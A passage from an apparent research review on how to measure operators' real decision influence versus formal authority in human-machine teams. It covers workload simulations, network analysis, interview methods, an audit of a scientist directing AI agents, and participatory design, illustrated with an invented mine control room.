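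This can determine whether a pilot can change the outcome in practice. In one scenario, air traffic control gave clearance to descend too late, so the aircraft had to descend quickly. In the two more automated versions, the flight computer kept the rate of descent within a preset limit. The pilot could override the limit, but the modellers assumed that the pilot would not notice it. In the two more manual versions, the pilot could directly command a steeper descent, and these versions performed better in this scenario. The automated versions did better in an unexpected tailwind, which required constant small adjustments.

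The hidden limit illustrates formal authority without the practical ability to act, since the pilot had the right to override the limit but did not know it existed. It does not show how often this happens. To find out, researchers would have to put real pilots in the same situation and see who notices the limit.

### Twenty-five ways to land three aircraft

Ijtsma and colleagues used WMC to vary execution and responsibility independently. They simulated three aircraft approaching Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. One came from the west and two from the east, 60 seconds apart, and the two streams then merged. The aircraft from the west could also ask to land first, for example because it was a medical flight, so that the other two had to manoeuvre in behind it. The four agents were three flight crews and one air traffic controller.

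The researchers grouped the work into eight functional blocks. They then defined five allocations, each of which gave the crews more of the work:

1. The controller has all eight blocks.
2. The crews have vertical profile control, aircraft configuration management and lateral control.
3. The crews also have speed control.
4. The crews also have lateral profile management.
5. The crews have everything, including vertical profile management, speed management and the management of abnormal situations.

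They applied these five divisions to both authority, meaning who executes each block, and responsibility. Pairing each division of authority with each division of responsibility produced 25 combinations. The table shows how many blocks are mismatched in each combination and who has to monitor them.

| | Crews responsible for 0 blocks | 3 blocks | 4 blocks | 5 blocks | 8 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
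| **Crews execute 0 blocks** | None | Crews monitor 3 | Crews monitor 4 | Crews monitor 5 | Crews monitor 8 |
| **3 blocks** | Controller monitors 3 | None | Crews monitor 1 | Crews monitor 2 | Crews monitor 5 |
| **4 blocks** | Controller monitors 4 | Controller monitors 1 | None | Crews monitor 1 | Crews monitor 4 |
| **5 blocks** | Controller monitors 5 | Controller monitors 2 | Controller monitors 1 | None | Crews monitor 3 |
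| **8 blocks** | Controller monitors 8 | Controller monitors 5 | Controller monitors 4 | Controller monitors 3 | None |

Twenty of the 25 combinations contain at least one mismatch. In the bottom left corner, the crews do all the work, but the controller is accountable for it. An analyst who looked only at who does the work would conclude that the controller had nothing to do.

The simulation also showed when the workload would be heaviest. In one combination, the crews executed speed control but the controller was responsible for it. The controller's workload peaked between 350 and 480 seconds into the run, and periods of heavy monitoring began at 100, 180 and 480 seconds. (The paper's caption swaps the two allocations, but the controller would then have had no mismatch to monitor.) An average over the whole run would have hidden these peaks, when the controller would have had the least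 time to question a crew's actions.

The agents also had to exchange information. They exchanged the most for taskwork when the air and ground sides each executed about half of it, because each side needed values that the other had set. A single agent that executed all the taskwork didn't need to exchange information for it. The amount exchanged for monitoring depended instead on the mismatches.

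As the crews executed more of the work, their task load rose and the controller's fell. But once the researchers added monitoring, the total demand on an agent depended more on what it was responsible for than on what it executed. Delegating a task may therefore do little to free up the person who is still responsible for it. For example, a controller responsible for the aircraft's speeds has to either adjust them or watch the crews do so.

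This does not fully explain the result, because executing work that someone else is responsible for also keeps an agent busy. If every executed action led to exactly one monitoring action, a simple count would make execution and responsibility equally important. Responsibility's larger effect presumably comes from details of the simulation that the paper does not explain. Ijtsma and colleagues present the totals in charts and give no statistical estimate of the difference, so the finding is better evidence that responsibility creates hidden work than of how much it creates.

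The simulated agents acted instantly and never made a mistake, and the responsible agent checked every mismatched action as soon as it happened. The researchers chose these assumptions deliberately, because if even perfect agents have too much work, the fault lies in the plan and better training will not fix it. This is a sensible way to test a design, but it leaves a supervisor nothing to correct. The monitoring actions were also placeholders that took up the agent's attention but could not change anything. In all 25 combinations, the model therefore gave monitoring no way to influence decisions.

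### Coactive design and who could help

WMC treats each action as the work of one agent. In *Coactive Design*, Matthew Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) argue that dividing a job into tasks and handing them out misses what makes teamwork difficult. (Eric Johnson, who led the NASA project, is a different researcher.) People and robots often contribute to the same task, and changing one party's share can affect the other's work in ways that are hard to predict. Coactive design therefore starts from how team members depend on each other.

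The analysis begins with capacity, which means the knowledge, skills, abilities and resources an agent needs to perform an activity competently by itself. An agent that lacks any of these is dependent, and interdependence is the set of relationships the parties use to manage such dependencies. A dependency is "hard" if the joint activity cannot go ahead without help, and "soft" if help is optional but could improve the result.

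Solving one dependency can create another. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a blind person with a guide dog. The dog meets the person's need for help navigating, but the person then needs a way to control where the dog goes. Handing work to a machine similarly creates a need to direct the machine. The designer has to provide for this by making each party's behaviour observable, predictable and directable.

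An analyst could apply these ideas to the invented mine on the day that rain washes out the edge of a haul road:

| Activity | Who has the capacity | Who could contribute | Dependency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the damage | A grader driver on that road | Nobody else, because the trucks' sensors miss it and the controller sees only what they detect | Hard: the controller needs the driver's report |
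| Stopping the trucks before they reach it | The controller, once informed | The driver, by reporting quickly | Hard: the trucks will not stop for damage that they cannot detect |
| Choosing another route | The dispatch software, with the superintendent's approval | The controller, who knows which ramps stay firm in the wet | Soft: the route can change without the controller's advice |

The controller's role description includes "final authority to stop any truck", but it does not mention the grader driver, on whom that authority depends in this case. If the driver has no radio channel to the control room, the controller cannot use that authority at all. The last row suggests that the documents do not mention the controller's route suggestions because nobody needs them.

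The analysis cannot show whether such suggestions change where the trucks go. A hard dependency does not prove influence either. If the driver always reports damage and the controller always then stops the trucks, the team needs both of them, but the controller's judgment may make no difference to the decision.

### Work organisation possibilities

Cognitive work analysis is a framework for modelling complex workplaces through what the work requires and what limits it. One of its phases, social organisation and cooperation analysis, concerns how people and machines could share the work. According to the NASA report, this phase covers how work is divided and coordinated, and how authority and responsibility for it are structured. A person or machine given a function must also have access to the information it requires.

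Naikar and Elix (2016), in *Integrated System Design*, extended the framework because workers often reorganise themselves in ways that no document describes. They cite a field study by Rochlin and colleagues of US aircraft carriers, which had a rigid formal hierarchy. During complex operations, lower-ranked personnel with the right information made critical decisions without approval from above, especially when time was short. There was no fixed informal hierarchy either, because the arrangement changed with the circumstances.

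Bigley and Roberts found that in a large US fire department, the formal lines of authority stayed the same during an emergency, but senior officers temporarily deferred to lower-ranked colleagues who knew more about the problem. They called this "authority migration", and it resembles Aghion and Tirole's concept of real authority.

Naikar and Elix responded with the work organisation possibilities diagram, which sets out the range of ways a team could organise its work, whatever the situation, rather than prescribing one arrangement. The aim is to design interfaces, training, teams and automation that support the whole range, including arrangements nobody has planned. The diagram can also cover many people and machines at once. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023) criticises current models of human-machine teaming for tending to assume one person working with one machine,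 which would leave out the superintendent and the grader driver.

A small version for the invented mine might cover two kinds of work, choosing routes and confirming that roads are clear. The dispatch software, the superintendent and the controller could all choose a route, since each has a view of the whole pit, but a field supervisor who can see only one road could not. The field supervisor or the grader driver could confirm that a road is clear, but the controller, several hundred kilometres away, could not. During a storm, the controller might choose the routes while the grader driver inspects the roads, even if neither normally does that work.

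Comparing this diagram with the coded role description shows where influence and formal authority could differ, as with the controller's informal say over routes. The reverse would happen if a procedure asked the controller to confirm that a road was clear, because the controller would have the right to confirm it but no means of doing so properly.

The diagram shows which arrangements are possible but not how often each one occurs, so an arrangement that a crew uses every night looks the same as one it has never tried. Naikar and Elix called for research to validate the approach and to establish whether it is feasible in industry. Johnson objected more broadly that the models in cognitive work analysis are static and qualitative and offer no way to check the analyst's suppositions. A researcher can reduce this problem by asking operators to look for missing or impossible arrangements, though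 workshops in which operators allocate functions themselves belong to participatory design.

### Putting a ceiling on influence

None of these methods measures decision influence, but an estimate of monitoring work can set an upper limit on it. Suppose each of the mine's twenty trucks brakes for an obstacle once every five minutes, and the controller is responsible for every such event. A controller who monitored as perfectly as the agents in the Schiphol simulation would make 240 checks an hour. At ten seconds each, the checks would take 40 minutes of each hour.

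If the controller's other duties leave only 25 minutes an hour for monitoring, the controller can check at most 150 of the 240 events, or 62.5%. The controller cannot have changed more than that share by watching and intervening, even with a formal right to intervene in all of them. The share could be far lower, and might be zero if the trucks always brake correctly. This limit does not cover other kinds of influence, such as persuading the engineers to change an alert threshold.

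An allocation also can't show whose judgment prevailed. Two controllers might work alternate shifts under the same procedures. One sends a stop command whenever the software recommends it, while the other checks the map, ignores some of the recommendations and stops trucks that the software would have let continue. A WMC model would give them the same functions, mismatches and monitoring duties, but the second controller has much more influence over which trucks stop.

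Adding a disagreement to the model would not solve this, because the modeller writes the rule that determines which speed a truck follows when the controller and the software set different ones. The researcher needs real people in a simulator, or observations from the mine. Pritchett and colleagues intended their metrics for both, and the count of resource conflicts would be a good place to start. Each conflict identifies a moment when the controller and the software set different values, so the researcher can check which value the truck followed.

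## How can observation and work records show who made a decision?

Researchers can distinguish between two controllers who have the same procedures and duties by watching them work, interviewing them about particular decisions, or tracing those decisions through records. These methods show who proposed, made and corrected decisions, which narrows down where an operator could have made a difference, but they don't directly measure the operator's influence.

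### Work as prescribed and work as done

Work as prescribed is what procedures and other role descriptions set out, and work as done is what people actually do. Safety researchers also use a broader term, "work as imagined", which *Naturalistic observations of multiteam interaction networks* (Moon, Sasangohar and colleagues, 2023), following Erik Hollnagel, defines as people's assumptions about how others should work. A manager's assumptions may differ from the written procedure as well as from practice. Hollnagel and Clay-Williams point out that researchers can study such differences without treating one version as right and the other as wrong.

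According to HindSight, an aviation safety magazine, some prescribed work never happens, while people do other work that nobody prescribed and that they may never mention. In the invented mine, the controller's route suggestions are unprescribed work. Suppose a procedure also tells the controller to check the map before acknowledging an alert, but a busy controller acknowledges ten alerts in a row without looking at it. The controller then has less influence than the documents assume.

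Moon and colleagues compared the intended and observed roles of three units in an emergency planning team. They took the intended roles from US national guidelines and expert interviews, and the observed roles from communication during simulated disasters at a training centre. The roles did not match, and the researchers concluded that written descriptions may not be enough for designing, training and evaluating such teams. A study of operator influence needs much the same design. However, Moon and colleagues judged the observed roles by each unit's position in the communication network, and a well-connected unit may only be passing messages on without making decisions.

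### The critical decision method

An observer can see that a controller stopped a truck but not why. The critical decision method fills this gap with a long interview about one demanding incident. Gary Klein, Roberta Calderwood and Donald MacGregor described it in 1989, after research on how fire commanders make decisions. In its usual form, the interviewer and the operator go over the same incident four times:

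1. The operator chooses an incident in which their judgment mattered and tells the story without interruption.
2. They build a timeline together and mark the decision points, where the operator could have acted differently.
3. The interviewer returns to each decision point and asks what the operator noticed, wanted to achieve and considered doing.
4. The interviewer asks "what if" questions, such as whether a less experienced person would have made the same choice.

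Suppose the software at the invented mine recommended slowing a truck on the north ramp, but the controller stopped the truck instead. In the third pass, the controller might explain that they had remembered how soft the ramp became after rain, which no sensor detected. In the fourth, they might say that a newcomer would have followed the recommendation. That would be evidence of decision influence, since the stop apparently depended on what this controller knew. But it rests on the controller's guess about what someone else would have done. The method also cannot show how often operators influence decisions this way, because they choose incidents in which their judgment mattered.

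Devitt (2022) proposed additional questions for these interviews, in a chapter on responsibility for civilian harm caused by military teams of people and AI. Devitt argues that people are morally responsible for a decision only if they had agency over it, knew the situation and were capable of acting. Researchers already have ways to measure situational awareness, so the new probes ask about three other things:

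- **Agency:** At which decision points did the operator feel free to apply their own considerations, and when exactly did that freedom end?
- **Capability:** At which points did the operator feel that they had the skills, knowledge and abilities to decide?
- **Responsibility:** At which points did the operator feel responsible, and how did they work out which person or system was responsible?

A controller's answers can change within a single incident. They might feel free when choosing which alert to open first, but not once a red alert requires them to stop a truck. They might feel responsible throughout, but capable only while the truck is far from the hazard and not with two seconds left. Feeling responsible without feeling free or capable would resemble Woods's double-bind, and researchers could easily miss it if they asked only a general question about the whole shift.

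Devitt presents the probes as a proposal and calls for more research on how operators experience responsibility. The probes measure how much influence operators think they have and whether they think they can act in practice. A controller can feel completely free while following every recommendation, so a researcher should compare the controller's answers with what the controller did.

### Hindsight, memory and candour

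Knowing how an incident ended changes how people judge it. In a 1975 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas. Participants who were also told an outcome thought it had been more likely beforehand than participants who weren't told. After a collision, a controller may remember the hazard as obvious, and the interviewer may mark a decision point where nobody could have seen one at the time. Both errors exaggerate the controller's chance to prevent the collision. After a near miss, hindsight can lead people to credit a stop with preventing a collision that might not have happened anyway.

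The wording of a question can also alter what people report. In a 1974 study, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students films of car accidents. Students who were asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other gave higher estimates than those asked the same question with the word "hit". An interviewer who asks when the controller "took over from the software" could likewise suggest a takeover that never occurred.

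Some operators accurately remember what they did but don't report it. *Three spaces for work-as-disclosed* (Shorrock, 2020) uses the term "work-as-disclosed" for what people say or write about their work. These accounts can differ from the work itself because people don't know enough about it, struggle to explain technical details or fear the consequences. A controller who could be disciplined for acknowledging alerts without reading them has good reason not to mention it.

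Researchers can reduce errors in people's accounts of a decision by interviewing them soon afterward, preferably before anyone knows the outcome, and by using logs to establish what was on the screen. Replaying a recording helps people remember the order of events, but it can show them details they missed at the time. The interviewer should therefore ask for their account before playing the recording.

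### Mapping a team with EAST

Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork, or EAST, covers a whole team. Walker, Gibson and colleagues, in *Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST)*, created it by combining several existing methods, including task analysis, social network analysis and the critical decision method. It is meant to describe what did happen, whereas cognitive work analysis models what could. An EAST study produces three networks:

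- A **task network** shows the team's tasks or goals, and how they follow or depend on one another.
- A **social network** shows who communicates with whom, and how often.
- An **information network** shows the concepts that the team uses and how they are connected.

Stanton, Roberts and Fay (2017), in *Up periscope*, used a shortened version of the method to study ten teams of eight people in a submarine simulator. Only one team came from the Royal Navy, and the rest were trained volunteers. Each team brought the submarine to periscope depth twice, once with 4 sonar contacts nearby and once with 13. The researchers transcribed the recordings and counted the messages each person sent to each of the others to build the social network. Software picked out the main concepts in the transcripts for the information network. For the task network, the researchers worked out from the recordings when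 each task took place, and experts checked the result.

The officer of the watch directs the submarine, but the operations officer and the sonar controller, who coordinate the work of turning sonar data into a picture of nearby vessels, each handled far more messages than the officer did. Sociometric status measures how many messages a person sends and receives relative to the size of the network. In the busier scenario, the operations officer scored 51, the sonar controller 48 and the officer of the watch 26. But the officer of the watch ranked first on closeness, which measures how directly a person can reach everyone else.

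Stanton and colleagues concluded that the officer's overall importance in the network was lower in the busier scenario, although the officer was still in charge of the submarine. Message counts suited the study's purpose, which included finding bottlenecks, but would be a poor guide to who decided where the submarine went.

During a British Army exercise, Walker, Stanton and colleagues (2009), in *Using an integrated methods approach to analyse the emergent properties*, recorded a command post at work and interviewed key personnel. Overall, the planning staff were more central (1.33) than the commander (1.11). In briefings, the commander scored 0.33 and everyone else present scored 0.11. When staff worked separately, the most central node was the planning materials, which included maps and whiteboards. They scored 0.67, and the commander 0.33. Since objects that cannot make decisions can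 score higher than the commander, a high centrality score does not by itself show who made a decision.

An EAST network is also limited by the data used to build it. Steane, Hart and colleagues (2023), in *Using EAST to Inform Systems Architecture Design*, built theirs from interviews with five mountain rescuers about a hypothetical search, with and without more advanced drones. The results can help designers anticipate new tasks, but they describe only how rescuers expect a search to go. Recordings of speech can miss what a controller does, because the controller may respond to alerts for an hour without speaking. The *Review on unobtrusive estimation of team processes underlying team situation awareness* suggests that behaviour such as key presses is more informative when a task prevents conversation. At the mine, the social network should therefore include the software as a node, with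 its alerts and the controller's commands as messages.

### A central position without influence

Suppose a storm disrupts communications at the invented mine, so the field supervisor, the controller and the dispatch superintendent can reach each other only through a radio clerk, who repeats every message word for word. The field supervisor reports water on the north ramp. The controller recommends closing the ramp, and the superintendent decides to close it.

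Moon and colleagues describe four standard measures of a node's importance. The table shows their values for this network, with each direct link counted as a distance of 1.

| Measure | Radio clerk | Each of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Degree: the number of direct contacts | 3 | 1 |
| Closeness: 1 divided by the total distance to everyone else | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| Betweenness: the number of other pairs whose shortest path passes through this person | 3 | 0 |
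| Eigenvector centrality: a relative score that is higher when a person's contacts also score highly | 1.73 | 1 |

The clerk ranks first on all four measures but has no influence on the decision. If a working radio channel replaced the clerk, the superintendent would receive the same report and recommendation, and would presumably still close the ramp. The other three people are tied on every measure, even though one supplied the crucial fact, one made the recommendation and one decided.

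The clerk might keep the ramp open by leaving the water out of the field supervisor's report, but the network would look the same because the clerk would still send the same number of messages to the same people. To detect the omission, a researcher would have to compare what the clerk heard with what the clerk passed on. Centrality can identify people who could influence a decision by filtering or delaying information, but only the content of the messages can show whether they did.

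### From event logs to decision provenance

System logs avoid the problems of memory, but they can still mislead. Devitt describes an Uber test car in autonomous mode that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. The car sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator grabbed the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, which switched the car to manual mode. A log that recorded only the mode at impact would therefore show a human in control. The full timings show that the operator had almost no chance to respond to the alert, although the operator might have intervened earlier if they had been watching the road instead of a phone.

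A log of commands also omits decisions to do nothing. If the mine's controller studies an alert and lets the truck continue, there is no command to record.

Decision provenance is a fuller record of who proposed, decided, corrected and carried out each action, and on what evidence. For the ramp closure, it would show that the field supervisor supplied the evidence, the controller proposed the closure and the superintendent made the decision. People need to capture this information as they work. Kalinin and colleagues tried to reconstruct decisions from the records of scientific microscopes but could not fully recover the reasons, according to *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026).

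### Auditing a scientist and a team of AI agents

Luthra and colleagues had a much richer record. In their study, which appeared in November 2026, one scientist and a team of AI agents mapped thin films of nanoparticles over three experiments and more than 50 hours. They worked at the National Synchrotron Light Source II at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, using an X-ray beamline, a station that directs an intense X-ray beam at a sample. The scientist set goals in ordinary language, and an agent called Team Lead turned them into tasks. Other agents ran the instrument, analysed the data, chose where to measure next and produced live plots. All of them communicated in writing, so the researchers had complete transcripts.

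An AI system then audited the transcripts in four stages:

1. **Labelling messages.** Two AI raters, who could not see who had sent a message, labelled its purpose as an idea, a decision, a finding, an error correction, a question, a status report or something else.
2. **Extracting events.** Two separate passes listed the ideas, decisions, findings and corrections in the relevant messages, since one message could contain several. An event stayed on the list if both passes found it, or if one did and two of three AI verifiers agreed. An instruction that raised a new action counted as both an idea and a decision, and repeats merged into the first appearance.
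3. **Linking events.** The system linked each decision to the ideas it took up and the evidence it relied on. It linked each correction to the mistaken claim, the message that first caught the mistake and the message that reported the fix. Two of three verifiers had to agree on each link.
4. **Tracing outcomes.** The system searched forward from each idea for the message that settled it, backward from each decision for earlier ideas, and forward again for reversals. It also linked decisions to changes in the code and to later results.

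In one case, the scientist noticed on a plot that the measured points still lay on a 0.05 mm grid, although the agents had set the minimum distance between measurements to 0.01 mm and Team Lead had confirmed the setting. This led the agent that chose the measurement positions to correct its code. A log of code changes would have shown only that agent's correction, not the scientist's part in it. Over the three experiments, the scientist was the first to catch 57 of 392 errors, about 15%, but reported fixing only one.

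### Why the scientist's shares differ

The scientist wrote less than 1% of the tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process) in each experiment but made 31–38% of the decisions. The scientist also made 51–55% of the decisions that were made by someone other than the idea's proposer. These percentages are shares of different totals, as the counts from the third experiment show.

| What the audit counted | Total | Scientist | Scientist's share |
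|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 2,564,000 | 6,000 | 0.2% |
| Messages | 1,551 | 268 | 17% |
| Decisions | 470 | 163 | 35% |
| Ideas that led to a decision, by who decided first | 455 | 182 | 40% |
| Those decided first by someone other than the proposer | 197 | 100 | 51% |

Token counts mostly reflect how much each participant writes. The scientist's messages averaged about 22 tokens, while Team Lead's averaged almost 2,000. A short reply like "Yes, go ahead" can commit the whole team to an hour of measurements, and a long status report may contain no decisions.

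The share of decisions weights every commitment equally, whether it is a new scientific objective or a minor technical choice, and regardless of who had the idea. It includes 56 instructions in which the scientist raised and decided something in the same message, as well as choices that Team Lead made about its own work.

The last row excludes every idea that its proposer decided. Of the 455 ideas, Team Lead decided 156 of its own, the scientist 82 and the other agents 20. Excluding these removes 64% of Team Lead's decisions but only 45% of the scientist's, so the scientist's share of decisions rises from 40% to 51%.

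The 51–55% figure is therefore the best of the three for showing how often the scientist judged other participants' proposals, but the 31–38% figure better shows who committed the team to a course of action. Quoted by itself, the token share would make the scientist look almost irrelevant, and the last figure would hide how much Team Lead settled alone.

These figures all measure who made a decision, which is not quite the same as decision influence. If the scientist approved something that Team Lead would have done anyway, the audit still counted it as the scientist's decision. Between 52% and 62% of the scientist's decisions used another participant's idea or evidence, and most of that input was Team Lead's ideas. This fits Park's argument about systems that propose the options. But 48–61% of the scientist's ideas led to code changes, compared with 36–45% of Team Lead's, so the scientist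 did more than approve proposals.

### How reliable the audit was

The audit's paired AI raters agreed closely when classifying messages and events, with kappas of at least 0.86 before any tie-break. Their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy because both raters were the same model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, with differently worded prompts. The agents under audit also ran on an Anthropic model. Luthra and colleagues therefore compared the results with the judgments of human annotators and two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

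| Check against the audit | Human annotators | OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of 60 messages | Kappa 0.44 and 0.48 | Kappa 0.68 and 0.71 |
| Whether each of 86 events was operational, or concerned method or science | Kappa 0.65 (one annotator) | Kappa 0.91 for both |
| Correction chains confirmed | 18 of 21 (86%) | 84% and 79% of 392 |
| Decision chains confirmed | 8 of 13 (62%) | 87% and 84% of 450 |

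The low human kappas for message purpose are partly due to the difficulty of the task. The sample deliberately included 17 messages on which the audit's own raters had disagreed, and the two annotators agreed with each other no better (0.47). Most disagreements were between similar categories, such as ideas and decisions. That distinction matters for influence, but the system used these labels only to choose which messages to examine for events, so a wrong label did not by itself credit someone with a decision.

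The chain checks were stricter, because a chain passed only if every link was right, including who got the credit for each step. The two models confirmed most of the decision chains. The human check covered only 13 chains and confirmed 8, so the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 36% and 82%. Each model confirmed 12 of the same 13 chains, including all five that the human check had rejected, and agreed with the human check on only 7. The models may have been too lenient or the human check too strict, and 13 chains are too few to tell which. The annotators' initials match those of two of the paper's authors, so they may not have been independent of the project.

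Luthra and colleagues also recalculated some results using only chains that both OpenAI models had confirmed. The share of all decisions that drew on another participant's input fell from 42–52% to 37–46%, so this finding held. They did not recalculate the scientist's 31–38% of decisions or 51–55% of other participants' ideas.

The results come from three experiments with one scientist, one beamline and one agent platform, so they might not apply elsewhere even if every label were correct. A scientist who trusted the agents more, or knew less about X-ray scattering, might have left many more choices to Team Lead. The transcripts also leave out anything the scientist thought but did not write, and any command given directly through the beamline's usual software.

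The audit did not measure the scientist's formal authority either. The agents' instructions included approval requirements, which a researcher could code the same way as the mine's procedures. Comparing these requirements with the chains would show whether the agents asked for approval when required, and how often the scientist refused. At the mine, the same comparison would require recordings of radio conversations and a log of every alert the controller opened, including those that led to no command.

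## What can participatory design measure?

Many of the decisions open to a controller on shift depend on choices that other people made earlier, such as which alerts the software shows and who may restart a truck. Researchers can study those choices through participatory design, in which the people who will use a system help shape it. Workshops can reveal how people currently make decisions, including undocumented habits. Researchers can then measure design influence by recording what happened to each operator's proposals, although neither the workshops nor these records measure decision influence directly.

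Participatory design began in Scandinavia in the 1970s, when researchers worked with trade unions that feared computers would replace skilled workers or take the skill out of their jobs. According to *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025), the movement treated influence over new technology as a worker's democratic right. It also relied on workers' knowledge. In the UTOPIA project of the early 1980s, newspaper graphic workers tried out computerised page layout on paper and cardboard mock-ups.

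The workshop methods of participatory design have since spread further than its political aims. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes participatory design, which sets out to challenge power structures, from co-design, which uses similar methods but usually lacks that aim. A researcher therefore can't infer from the word "participatory" that anyone at the sessions had power over the result.

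### Finding decisions that documents leave out

*Understanding Data Usage when Making High-Stakes Frontline Decisions in Homelessness Services* (2025) describes a fairly typical sequence. The researchers interviewed frontline staff and observed one of their meetings, then held a workshop in which staff discussed the early findings and produced three joint sketches of a new tool. They built a working prototype from those ideas and brought it back to staff for an hour of feedback and brainstorming. They held another session partway through deployment.

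At the invented mine, a workshop might include a walk-through of the night when rain washed out the edge of a haul road. The facilitator describes the situation a few minutes at a time. At each point, the controllers, the dispatch superintendent and a grader driver say what they would notice, what they would do and who could stop them. The driver might explain that when nobody in the control room answers the radio, drivers park the grader across the ramp, and the trucks detect an obstacle and stop. In practice, then, drivers can stop trucks on that ramp, although no role description gives them the right to do so.

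The controllers might then admit to a workaround of their own. They aren't allowed to redirect trucks, but they can mark a road as "under inspection", which makes the dispatch software reroute them. The log records an inspection that never took place, and not the controllers' decision to redirect the trucks.

In role-play, participants act out a situation instead of describing it. For example, a controller might have to phone the superintendent at three in the morning to ask for a route change. If the person playing the superintendent agrees before hearing the reason, the group can discuss whether requiring that approval ever stops a change. A working prototype can show more than role-play because it makes people respond to events as they happen, and their responses may not match what they said they would do. It can also log how long they take to respond, which is evidence of their practical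 ability to act.

*Robotic capabilities framework* (2025) recommends organising these sessions around tasks, because workers can more easily imagine different relationships with a robot when they start from their everyday work. It also treats the division of labour as negotiated and changing with the situation. Asking "who reopens the ramp after a storm?" is therefore likely to produce better answers than asking "how much autonomy should the trucks have?"

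Participatory design sessions mainly give the researcher claims to check. The account of the parked grader may describe a nightly habit or a single event that makes a good story, and only observation or records of work as done can show which. Controllers also face no penalty for stopping production in role-play, so they may be bolder in a workshop than on shift.

### Dividing the tasks with stakeholders

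Waterson, Older Gray and Clegg (2002), in *A Sociotechnical Method for Designing Work Systems*, gave such workshops a more definite structure. A sociotechnical method considers people, their organisation and their technology together. In this one, stakeholders, including the system's end users, work through three stages:

1. They consider how to organise and design the work system as a whole.
2. They divide tasks among the people.
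3. They divide the tasks that involve technology between people and machines.

A set of decision criteria prompts them to consider the design of jobs and the organisation as well as the technology. At the mine, they might first discuss whether one control room should run all three pits, then whether the controller or the superintendent should choose routes in a storm, and finally whether the software may restart a truck by itself. This order lets them discuss people's jobs before what the machine can do.

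*Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) argues that task allocation should leave individuals and groups some autonomy in decision-making and give them reasons to communicate with other people. Under these job-design criteria, the controller might keep a task that the software could do slightly faster.

Waterson and colleagues illustrated the method with a workshop on redesigning part of a naval command and control system. Their evaluation was preliminary and relied on the participants' views. Such views are reasonable evidence of whether people can use a method, but they cannot establish that the resulting allocation was better than one engineers would have produced alone, or that the participants changed the system the navy eventually used.

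A researcher could get closer to measuring influence by asking each participant to allocate the tasks privately before the workshop. Suppose the controllers and engineers disagree about 8 of 20 tasks, and the final allocation follows the engineers on 6 of them. The controllers' influence over the disputed tasks looks small, even if they spoke more than anyone else and the final allocation matches their wishes on 14 of the 20 tasks. This comparison isn't perfect, because some controllers may have changed their minds after hearing a good argument.

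Stakeholders' preferences may also matter less than the machine's performance. In *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (2011), de Winter and Dodou defend the 1951 list because it captures the most important regularity of automation: a function goes to the machine if the machine does it better than a person. They acknowledge that the list leaves out job satisfaction and organisational context. But they argue that adding variables doesn't make a model more credible, and that researchers have tested many newer allocation models only in laboratories. If they are right, controllers should have little say over who steers the trucks and more over judgments that no machine clearly makes better, such as when to reopen a doubtful road.

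*Function allocation in complex systems* (2013) proposed a wider approach called macroergonomics, which looks at function allocation across the whole organisation rather than only at individual tasks. The people who commission and sponsor a system would consider allocation together with those who design, implement and use it. This would be an explicit, transparent stage early in the project. Stakeholders would base their choices on evidence, discuss them in terms of risk and revise them with methods such as scenario planning.

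Timing matters because design teams often turn to sociotechnical tools after choosing most of the technology, when little can still change. An explicit stage also leaves a record of who decided what. Without that stage, a software engineer laying out a menu may in effect decide that controllers cannot restart a truck, without anyone recognizing it as a decision about authority. The 2013 article argued for this way of working but did not test whether it gives end users more influence.

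### Tracing proposals to their outcomes

Attending or enjoying a workshop is not evidence of influencing the design. According to *Co-Designing in Social VR* (2019), all its workshop participants reported that they had contributed to their project, but nobody had formally assessed the effect on the design.

Researchers can use proposal tracing to assess how much operators influence a system's design. They number each proposal when someone first makes it, and note who made it and which decision or right it would change. They then follow it until the design team adopts, changes or rejects it, and record who decided and why. Objections count as proposals too, since an operator who keeps a bad feature out of the system has influenced its design.

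The Participation Ledger, which Mushkani proposed in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026), is a close published model. It is a machine-readable record that links each contribution, such as a workshop comment or an incident report, to a specific change in an AI system, and links that change to before-and-after tests that people can rerun on later versions. At the mine, one test might replay a wet-road alert to check that a promised warning appears. The test would catch a proposal that the team accepted in a meeting but never built, or one that a later update removed.

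Mushkani derived the ledger's requirements from documents about four urban AI projects, which recorded participation mostly as narrative. The only test of the ledger so far is a minimal technical check of its data format. The ledger's usefulness depends on whether organisations will keep such detailed records, including records of what they refused.

Suppose the invented mine's controllers make 30 proposals during a redesign of the control room, with these results:

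| Subject of the proposal | Total | Adopted | Changed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen layout and alert wording | 11 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Shift handovers and reports | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Routes | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Stopping rights | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Alert thresholds | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| **All proposals** | **30** | **12** | **6** | **12** |

The team adopted 12 of the 30 proposals (40%), and the company could truthfully say that it acted on 60% if it counted those adopted with changes. But the team accepted none of the controllers' nine proposals on stopping rights and alert thresholds, even in changed form, and these do most to determine when a controller can intervene.

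This is unlikely to be bad luck. If the 12 adoptions had fallen at random among the 30 proposals, the chance of all 12 falling among the other 21 would be the number of ways to choose 12 from 21, divided by the number of ways to choose 12 from 30. That is 293,930 / 86,493,225, or about 0.3%. The calculation assumes that nothing connected the decisions, however, and one manager's refusal to discuss stopping rights could have disposed of five proposals at once. The researcher needs the reasons and the names of the deciders to find out. Four entries from the record might read:

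| Proposal | Outcome | Reason | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show when someone last inspected the road beside each alert | Adopted | Cheap, and the data already existed | Software team leader |
| Let controllers close a ramp for an hour | Changed to a request that the superintendent must accept | The superintendent approves routes | Dispatch superintendent |
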